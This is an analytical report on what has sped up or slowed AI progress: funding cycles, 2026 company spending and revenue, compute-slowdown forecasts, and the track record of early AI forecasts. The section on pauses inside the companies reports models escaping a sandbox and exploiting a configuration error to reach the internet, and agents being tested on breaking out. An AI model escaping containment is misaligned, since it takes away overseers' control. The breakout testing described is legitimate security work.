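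Slow progress came first in this case. In 1963, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already called the results of machine translation mediocre. He thought really good translation would require the computer to have some primitive notion of meaning, which he considered a formidable next step.

It is harder to tell whether the cancellation slowed progress further. The statistical methods that later improved translation needed cheap computing and large amounts of text, and researchers had neither in 1966. More money would probably have paid for more hand-written rules. It might also have kept people in the field who would have tried statistics sooner, but no comparable programme shows what they would have achieved.

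In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a critical report on AI research, which the British government used as the basis for ending support at all but two universities. The histories that Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s, if not before, most AI researchers had also begun to see how difficult human-level AI would be. Their programs had worked on carefully simplified problems but did badly on larger ones.

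One funding cut in the United States had less to do with AI's own record. The Mansfield Amendment required DARPA, the military research agency, to fund research tied to specific missions instead of more basic work. Because the rule wasn't a response to AI's performance, it comes closer than the other episodes to showing the effect of losing support. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, says the amendment caused difficulties for basic research, but the promise of useful applications kept total funding up. Many researchers moved from general problem-solvers to programs for narrow tasks. The amendment may have encouraged this move, although Nilsson also attributes it to general systems being very hard to build.

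Neural networks may have suffered more from lost support. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that simple neural networks could not do certain things, and, according to Russell and Norvig, research funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing. The proofs didn't apply to later, more complex networks, so they may have led funders to abandon a good idea. But even with funding, neural networks would have had to wait for suitable hardware, so the lost funding could account for only part of the delay.

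In the 1980s, companies were at first quick to adopt expert systems, which apply a specialist's decision rules to one narrow task. R1, the first commercial success, configured orders for the computer maker DEC and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development. Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

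Public funding for AI followed. Japan announced its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1981, the United States responded with a research consortium, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. Fear of falling behind Japan seems to have done at least as much as any new result in AI to bring this money back.

Expert systems spread without becoming much more capable. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank, another prominent AI researcher, argued that these systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computers were cheaper. If they were right, the industry grew several hundredfold while its methods hardly changed. At a panel discussion that year, AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations could lead to an "AI winter", a term still used today.

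The boom ended after the systems could not do what many buyers had expected, so slow progress again came before the loss of support. The bust's effect on later progress is uncertain. Much of the money had gone into applying known methods, so losing it probably hurt sales more than research, but the same companies also employed researchers.

### Disagreement over when funding fell

Histories of AI don't agree on when the money disappeared, or even on whether total funding fell in the 1970s.

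| Account | Timing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Setbacks from 1966 to 1973 | Cuts in machine translation and neural networks, then Lighthill's report |
| Some other histories | First AI winter from about 1973 | Less DARPA money and the British cuts |
| Nilsson | Boom from about 1975 to 1985 | Government and industry money for applications |
| Danny Hillis, as Pamela McCorduck reports | "Explosive growth" at MIT in 1974, doubts a few years later | His memory of the laboratory as a student |

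Most of these accounts can be true at once. A government can cancel one line of research while total spending rises, and a cut in Britain needn't affect a laboratory in Massachusetts. When the boom ended is just as unclear. Nilsson dates the end of the good years to about 1985, while Russell and Norvig describe an industry that kept growing until 1988.

Muehlhauser did not compile yearly funding totals, though he lists this among the questions he would have liked to pursue. Without such totals, nobody can calculate how strongly progress responded to money in those decades. The familiar account, that funding disappeared and AI then stopped progressing, fits some parts of the field better than others.

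### What companies and investors are spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together made over $210 billion of capital expenditures (capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Capex is spending on long-lived assets, which for these companies are now mostly data centres and the equipment in them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares the companies' spending plans for the year as they stood at different dates.

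| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft had planned in July to spend $175 billion but cut the figure because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the cut is weak evidence about willingness to spend. The quarterly figures are unaudited, and not all of the money goes to AI, let alone to training new models.

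These companies used to cover such investment comfortably with cash from their operations. In the first nine months of 2025, they spent $257.4 billion on property and equipment, or 64% of the $401.7 billion in cash their operations produced. In the same months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion out of $498 billion, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back shares, on which they had spent over $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

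Further growth depends increasingly on outside investors. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash available for it.

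Shareholders have become less comfortable with this. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results. Alphabet's shares fell by 13%, though this was partly because of Google's search business and not only AI spending.

### What customers are paying

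Anthropic's IPO filing made its revenue public. The table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) with the third-quarter figure from Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | Annual accounts |
| 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts |
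| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Interim, treat as unaudited |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Interim, treat as unaudited |

US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited interim ones. Revenue grew 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third.

The filing also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, a figure Nolan (2026) put in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Most of that loss came from accounting rules that required Anthropic to record a loss when its rising valuation made the notes that investors could convert into shares more valuable. The operating loss, which is closer to the result of the business itself, was $693 million.

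OpenAI's figures are less reliable because they are leaked and unaudited. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) adds an operating loss of $10.9 billion, citing press reports on the company's presentation to investors.

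Adding the operating loss to revenue gives each company's operating costs, and from those, the share that customers cover.

| Third quarter of 2026, unaudited | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Implied operating costs | $20.9 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Share that revenue covers | 48% | 97% |

The two revenue figures aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). But the gap in the last row is far too large for this accounting difference to explain all of it. OpenAI needs investors to cover about half of its current costs, while Anthropic needs them mainly to grow.

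Anthropic plans to grow a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, or almost 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can't keep those commitments without much higher sales or far more capital.

Estimates of its current spending vary. Israel National News puts spending on infrastructure and computing at nearly $9 billion in the first half of the year and about $5 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter is nearly twice as high, possibly because the two count different costs. Computing took roughly 30% to 60% of that quarter's revenue, depending on which estimate is right.

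Falling investor confidence affected the price of Anthropic's shares in its November IPO, but it didn't keep the company from raising money. Prospective buyers had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. After the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, fell by 6.4% on 5 November, they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, The Paypers reports. Anthropic sold a record $81.3 billion of shares and received about $79.4 billion of that itself, more than twice what its customers had paid in the first nine months of the year.

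OpenAI may have a harder time raising money. Its annualised revenue (the current pace of sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The company had told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of the year. The flat revenue could affect its next funding round if investors conclude that customers will not eventually cover the costs, though it doesn't reduce what OpenAI can already spend.

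### Pauses inside the companies

A company can decide to stop even when it has money, chips and legal permission. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

The second pause began in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after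 the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Neither article includes a measured effect on capability, and the usual measures could hardly detect one. The best ECI score rises by about 14 points a year, so stopping all progress for 11 days would have held it back by 0.4 points. A single model's score is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, which is nearly three months of progress. OpenAI's pause was also far from a complete stop in the field, because its competitors continued.

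Indirect delays could be larger. A model that finishes training late may delay the next one, and tighter security slows experiments even after training resumes. Researchers can recover some of the time by working on something else, as OpenAI's did in August when they moved processors to other models. The pause may even have prevented a longer interruption by letting researchers fix flaws before another escape.

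Some people in the industry want a much longer slowdown. In a September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI safer (quoted in Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). At the present trend, the ECI rises 14 to 28 points in one to two years, so a delay that long would be easy to see in the data.

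It is doubtful that Anthropic would slow AI development alone. On the day of the IPO, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own and will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. He also thinks its core business plan is "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, with the warning that it would otherwise lose to rivals.

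A company may be willing to delay one model that looks dangerous but unwilling to give up its place in the race. At Anthropic, ordinary shareholders couldn't overturn such a delay by vote, though they could refuse to buy more shares. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which gives staff some formal say.

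### Legal limits

Governments can slow a company against its will, but how much depends on whether the company has an alternative. According to LaC News24, US export rules prohibit selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but do not stop those companies from using such chips remotely. A Chinese developer that can rent computing abroad therefore keeps some access, at extra cost and risk. Comparing Chinese and American models would not isolate the effect of the rules, because the companies also differ in money, staff and methods.

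Local opposition can also delay a data centre by holding up planning permission, but the delay slows capability gains only if the developer has no other site or supplier. A developer that needs a gigawatt in one place has few alternatives, so it is more exposed to delays than one that can spread its work over many small sites.

Courts could also limit AI development. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic, accusing it and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. The pending case does not itself restrict development, but it may make managers and investors more cautious.

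### Turning slower spending into years of delay

None of these obstacles has yet caused a slowdown long enough to measure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate how slower growth in compute would affect the 50% time horizon. Their model doesn't depend on why compute grows more slowly, so it applies whether the cause is cautious investors or a shortage of electricity.

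The first equation makes the time horizon, Y, depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is a function that the data have to determine. For the improvement of A, they use the Jones law of motion but put experimental compute, E, in the place of researchers. After a while, A then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute, the result is

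growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

with all growth rates in logarithms. Here ε is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute, with the algorithms unchanged. The 1 in the brackets stands for larger training runs, and λ/β for the better algorithms that come from more experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite a value of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, the horizon should grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute (0.454 × (1 + 0.95)). At OpenAI, the two grew at about the same rate between 2018 and 2025.

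If the multiplier stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14. Extending the horizon from 2.5 hours to a working month of about 170 hours takes roughly six doublings, which is three and a half years at the old pace and seven at the new one.

The main scenario uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030 and assumes that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. It also assumes that computation per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, compute grows at its past rate until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

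| Milestone | Version of the model | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | Main | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | Main | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | Main | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success | Diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Suppose the doubling time jumps from 7 to 21 months in 2028. Each remaining doubling then takes 14 months longer, so a milestone two doublings away arrives 28 months late and one four doublings away arrives 56 months late.

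### How far to trust the delays

The most questionable assumption is that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress. It rules out a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware. Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only until such an acceleration begins, if it ever does. In earlier work, Whitfill and Wu produced one estimate that supports the assumption and one that contradicts it.

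They also tried a version in which human researchers contribute. With staff growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth of compute slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If staff grew 2x to 3x a year, as other estimates for the leading companies suggest, and compute grew about as fast as the horizon, the slowdown under their formula would be roughly 35% to 40%. More human researchers reduce the slowdown but don't prevent it. Large numbers of AIs doing research could make a bigger difference, though they would need chips too.

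The evidence for a constant ε comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training method but differ in compute. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95% after correcting for how well each model divided its compute between size and data. Most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive. The version of the forecast with diminishing returns accounts for the levelling-off, and it raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. Because the forecast is so sensitive to a slight levelling-off, it is useful for comparing scenarios but not for choosing a date.

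The baseline forecast looks too slow. With a doubling time of 7 months, AI should have taken about 19 months to go from 2.5 to 16 hours, but it took less. The one-month milestone may therefore come before 2029 if compute keeps growing. Faster progress would also shorten the delay caused by the slowdown, because AI would reach more milestones before the slowdown began.

The recent speed-up raises a further problem for the model. If the time horizon is growing faster while compute grows at the same rate as before, the two are not proportional, and something else must have contributed. We can't tell from training compute alone whether total compute sped up too, because companies may have expanded their experiments faster than their training runs, and few of them publish enough to check.

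The model still gives a rough estimate of what current investment plans would mean. Capex at the four big companies grew 1.93x between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. If it rose from about $730 billion this year to the $1,163 billion that Bank of America considers possible, growth would fall to 1.59x. With computation per dollar improving by 1.49x a year, growth in new computing capacity would fall from 2.9x to 2.4x. That is an 18% drop in logarithmic terms, which would lengthen a doubling time of four months to just under five. Capex is a poor stand-in for research compute, since most of the new chips may end up serving customers. But by this estimate, there would be a mild slowdown even in a year when investors provide over a trillion dollars, because the pace in the model depends on how fast spending grows, not on how large it is.

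## Forecasts from 1950 to the 2000s

The first people to forecast AI worked from a few slow computers, some promising programs and rough ideas about the brain, with no trends in budgets or compute to extend. Several of them still set out what would have to improve before machines could think, so each part of their forecasts can be scored separately.

### Turing's three estimates

Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

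The storage estimate forecast supply well. The Manchester computer he used as an example held about 165,000 bits, so capacity had to grow 6,000-fold to reach his target, or 1.19x a year for fifty years. The target equals 125 megabytes, about the main memory of an ordinary personal computer in 2000.

Turing's figure of 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, looks far too low as an estimate of what the imitation game requires. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran the game with five-minute conversations, after instructing the models to play a particular character. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, also met Turing's standard, but it takes up 6.5 × 10¹² bits in the usual 16-bit format, 6,500 times his figure. A much smaller program might also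 work, but nobody has built one that small.

The main forecast therefore came true about 25 years late. Some people would say 14 years, because a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges at a London event in 2014. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which made its odd answers and poor English more believable.

Turing considered the problem "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand binary digits of program a day, and he estimated that about sixty workers could finish the job in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. Working every day of the year, they would produce 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, enough to fill the machine's store. He saw little need for faster machines, since the parts comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster.

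Both judgements were wrong. No team wrote a successful player by hand, and speed mattered a great deal. Llama 3.1 needs roughly 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each token, which would have taken a 1950 machine doing a thousand additions a second more than 25 years.

But Turing disliked his own labour estimate and wanted a quicker method. He suggested writing a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. That is much closer to how developers make language models today. He underestimated how much education the program would need, assuming it would take about as much work as a human child's. Children hear roughly a hundred million words by their early teens, while leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens.

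Turing's remaining forecast was about educated opinion, which he expected to change enough by the end of the century that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". By 2000 people did say that a slow computer was "thinking", but anyone who meant it literally could still expect to be contradicted. Turing gave no way to measure this forecast, and on a strict reading it failed. It is also only loosely related to social acceptance, because people can pay for a machine without agreeing that it thinks.

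### What Good and Simon wrote

I. J. Good, the mathematician who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, made four dated forecasts in eleven years. Muehlhauser consulted the original sources.

| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" (1972–1989) |
| 1962 | A machine that could learn like a child and then design a better one | 1978 |
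| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | "more probable than not" before the end of the century |
| 1970 | The same | "c. 1994 ± 10" |

Good's 1959 range assumed that someone would build the machine within a hundred years, which he thought likely but not certain. In 1959 he expected to wait 20 years, and in 1970 he expected to wait 24.

In his 1962 forecast, Good reasoned that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a baby and only about a million of those years were in human form. Spending many times more would then give the intelligence of a baby, and spending a little more than that would give a baby Newton. People would educate the machine and have it design a larger and cheaper successor.

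Good therefore expected progress to come first from a basic design developed inside the field, then from money and hardware to scale it up, and finally from AI that does research. The design took decades longer than he expected. His view of scaling has held up better, since developers have made Transformers far more capable largely by spending more on the same design. He also estimated that an ultraintelligent machine would cost 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or $50 million to $5 billion, with a middle value of $500 million. That middle value is roughly $5 billion in today's money, which AI companies can now afford, but his estimate can't be tested yet because no ultraintelligent machine exists.

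Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, made some forecasts that were less wild than those he is known for. In a 1957 talk he claimed that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected the range of problems they could handle to match that of the human mind "in a visible future", but gave no year. He expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would write music that critics found beautiful.

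The chess forecast was 30 years too early. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the talk. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field in which early researchers hoped that a program able to play great chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. The way Deep Blue won undermined that hope, because it used special chips that examined about 200 million positions a second and were of little use for anything else.

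In 1960, Simon wrote his best-known line, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Popular accounts leave out his surrounding discussion of comparative advantage, the economic principle that people keep the jobs in which machines outperform them least. He expected people to keep work that needs flexible movement in rough surroundings, some kinds of unfamiliar problem-solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face.

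Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI. Even so, the technical claim was wrong, because the machines of 1980 could not do most office work, let alone all work. Simon's forecast of which jobs would be hardest to automate was much better. Handling objects in untidy surroundings is still difficult for robots, long after computers became able to write essays.

The most extreme quotation of the period may be made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and other researchers accused the reporter of inventing quotations. The same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong. In 1967 Minsky had published a forecast that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That forecast was also too optimistic, but its error was decades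 smaller than that of the *Life* prediction.

### Hardware soon, ideas later

Claude Shannon made a more careful forecast in 1961 that separated hardware from ideas. He was almost certain that within a decade engineers would shrink electronic components as drastically as they had by replacing vacuum tubes with transistors. Intel sold its first microprocessor, a processor on a single chip, in 1971.

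Shannon was much less sure what to do with them. He thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer that works on many things at once and spreads each function over many components. Designing it could require "very penetrating insights". In 1963 he added that even if researchers had ten billion circuit elements, they wouldn't know how to connect them to simulate a brain. He expected nothing spectacular from this approach for a decade or two.

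This describes neural networks on parallel chips fairly well, half a century before they succeeded. Shannon set no date for success, which made it easier to be right, but unlike Simon and Good, he got the order of events right.

John McCarthy, who co-organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, later came to a similar view. In a 1977 article that Muehlhauser quotes, he said that AI would take five to 500 years and needed 1.7 Einsteins and three tenths of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins coming first. He was joking, but he was also making an unusually clear claim about what drives progress, which was that money would not help much until someone had the right ideas. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, so three tenths of it would be over $10 billion today. Spending on computing reached that level only after the Transformer.

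### The 1972 poll

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that hardly anyone expected it in under 20 years, so most of the 27% must have chosen 20 years itself.

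The 20-year forecasts expired in 1992 and the 50-year forecasts in 2022, and no machine could do everything an adult can by either date. More than half of the respondents were therefore too optimistic. The 42% who chose "more than 50 years" were right, but that option has no upper limit, so it includes never as well as any date from 2023 onward.

The poll did not divide progress into its sources. Two people might both have answered "50 years", one because she was waiting for faster computers and the other because he was waiting for a theory of language, and we can't tell who had the better reason. Muehlhauser also notes that the respondents apparently didn't give confidence levels, so someone with a vague hunch counted as much as someone nearly certain.

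Another question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered considered the risk negligible, most of the others considered it substantial, and a few considered it overwhelming. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on human-level AI before 2005.

### Product forecasts from the 1973 Delphi survey

A Delphi survey questions experts in several rounds and shows them the group's answers between rounds. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, invented the method for long-range forecasting. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) applied it to AI products instead of intelligence in general. They asked when each product would exist as a prototype, when it would be on sale, and how desirable its uses and consequences would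 be.

These questions nearly separate the drivers. A prototype depends mostly on work inside the field, a commercial product also needs cheap enough hardware, and the desirability question concerns social acceptance.

The four researchers described the prototype forecasts in IEEE Spectrum (1974), a magazine for engineers. Forty-one experts took part. The table lists six of the products, with outcomes taken from each technology's later history.

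| Product | State of the art in 1974 | Prototype expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Could tell apart 50 to 100 people | Late 1970s | Police matched fingerprints by computer in the 1980s, but ordinary photographs of faces took until the 2010s |
| Factory robot with eye–hand coordination | Mostly repetitive work without vision | About 1980 | Robots with simple vision arrived on time, but flexible assembly is still hard |
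| Automatic diagnostician | A separate program for each medical field | About 1980 | Narrow programs worked, with a doctor entering the findings |
| Universal game player | A separate program for each game | 1980 | DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone in 2017 |
| Robot tutor close to a human teacher | Students could interrupt with questions | Early 1980s | Free conversation with a tutor came with the language models of the 2020s |
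| Typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a typist | 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time | Mid-1980s | Dictation at normal speed went on sale in 1997, and Microsoft claimed human accuracy in 2016 |

The experts were right about which products were possible and roughly right about the dates of limited versions, such as a robot that finds parts on a conveyor belt or a program that diagnoses one group of diseases. The versions they had described, which had to cope with any voice, any game or any pupil, came 30 to 40 years late. A separate workshop was no more accurate. Its participants agreed that all the pictured products would probably be available within 15 years, by 1989.

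The researchers already knew about two obstacles. Programs couldn't find a good representation of a problem on their own, so a person had to supply one for each new task. They also couldn't pick out the relevant parts of a picture or a stretch of speech. The expected dates depended on researchers solving both problems in about a decade. Neural networks eventually solved much of both by learning their own representations, but that took far more computing power and data than anyone had in 1974.

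The survey's social forecasts are harder to score, although several of the concerns were sensible. Firschein and colleagues expected talking typewriters to displace secretaries or change their jobs. Typists became much rarer, but largely because word processors let other people do their own typing, well before computers could take dictation. Firschein and colleagues also reported fears that governments would use automatic identification to monitor individuals, and some governments now do this with face recognition. They proposed a review board for the safety of intelligent machines, modelled on medical review boards.

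In their article, they warned that people tend to overestimate what is possible soon and underestimate what is possible later. The experts' dates fit the first tendency.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and the speed of the brain

After the disappointments of the early 1970s, few experts published dates for human-level AI. The collection Muehlhauser studied has only three forecasts by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extended the trend in computing power until it matched an estimate of the human brain's computing power.

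The method combines an estimate of the operations per second needed to match a brain with the rate at which computing gets cheaper. The forecaster uses these to calculate the year in which a machine of that speed will reach a given price. The calculation doesn't include new algorithms. Moravec assumed that they would follow from better hardware, because in his experience AI programs improved about as fast as researchers got better computers.

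Moravec estimated the brain's speed from the retina. The retina itself detects edges and movement, and engineers had written programs that did the same job. In 1998 he calculated that matching a retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used the number of connections between neurons instead. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

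| Forecast | Operations per second | Price and date | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million by 2010 | $10 million bought roughly ten times as much by 2008 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 by 2030 | A $700 graphics card reached it in 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Cheap machines in the 2020s | A $700 graphics card reached it in 2020, in low-precision arithmetic |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 by about 2020 | A card at that price was a few hundred times too slow |

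The rest of the computer adds to the price of the graphics cards, but not by enough to change the result. The hardware Moravec forecast arrived on time or early, but Kurzweil's did not arrive on time. At the recent rate of 1.49x a year, closing a gap of a few hundredfold would take about 15 years.

Capability came later than the hardware. In 2010, when Moravec's $10 million machine was already out of date, no program could reliably name the objects in ordinary photographs. In 2019, the best language models could complete software tasks that take a person a few seconds.

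One reason is that the forecasts were based on the speed needed to run a mind, and training one takes far more computation. A brain that does 10¹⁴ operations a second does about 6 × 10²² in its first twenty years. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶, more than 1,500 times as much, and the resulting models still can't replace a good employee. With Kurzweil's higher figure for the brain's speed, the ratio is about eight. So an estimate based on learning would have given later dates than one based on speed, at least with today's training methods.

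Kurzweil expected the software to come from researchers scanning the brain in detail and copying how it works, which makes neuroscience his second driver. The systems that succeeded owe little to brain scans. His date for a computer passing the Turing test, 2029, may still be right. Computers can now pass five-minute versions, but his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews. If he wins, he will have been right about the date despite being wrong about hardware prices and brain scanning.

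Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers grade the many smaller predictions in Kurzweil's book. They rated more than half of the predictions for 2019 as clearly wrong, a considerably worse result than for the 2009 predictions. This is a broader test than the Turing test bet, but many of the predictions concern gadgets and habits rather than AI.

### Which part went wrong most often

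Forecasts of what hardware would exist were the most reliable. The storage Turing predicted, the tiny components Shannon predicted and the processors Moravec predicted all arrived about when expected or sooner. The main exception was Kurzweil's thousand-dollar computer.

Forecasts of what the hardware would achieve were repeatedly wrong, nearly always because they were too early. Early researchers overestimated their programs, which is the usual explanation, but they also greatly underestimated how much computing power they would need. Turing saw no need for faster machines. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704.

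The two errors reinforced each other. If existing machines are fast enough, only a clever program is missing, and a talented group might write one in ten years. Anyone who had known that the methods would need a million times more computing power could have seen from the trend in computing prices that ten years was far too short. That trend was available by the 1960s, but nobody knew how to estimate the computing power required until researchers had scaling laws.

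Forecasts from this period hardly mentioned data, apart from Turing's remarks on education, and they mentioned money almost as rarely. Good estimated the price of his machine but didn't forecast whether anyone would pay it, and the funding cuts of the 1970s surprised many of the people they affected.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye (2013) found that, across many technologies, quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. Moravec's hardware dates fit the finding about quantitative methods. The Delphi survey fits the finding about experts well, since most of the products it covered now exist in some form.

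But Fye also found that forecasts overestimate the waiting time about as often as they underestimate it. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though Fye could not tell why from the data. The AI forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s don't fit that pattern. Either the arrival of human-level AI is unusually hard to predict, or the forecasts that people still quote are unrepresentative.

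### A small sample from a few circles

Muehlhauser sorted a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI by who had made them. About 70% came from three sources, which is good reason to doubt that the sample is representative. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

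Contractors working with MIRI compiled the collection. MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's co-founders belonged to the 1990s group, so the contractors could easily find forecasts from those circles. A search that started from machine learning conferences, for example, might have produced a different set.

Forecasters in the same circle also read one another, so their forecasts are not independent. If ten of them use Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and it is wrong, all ten forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, and that one error will look like ten failures of the hardware method.

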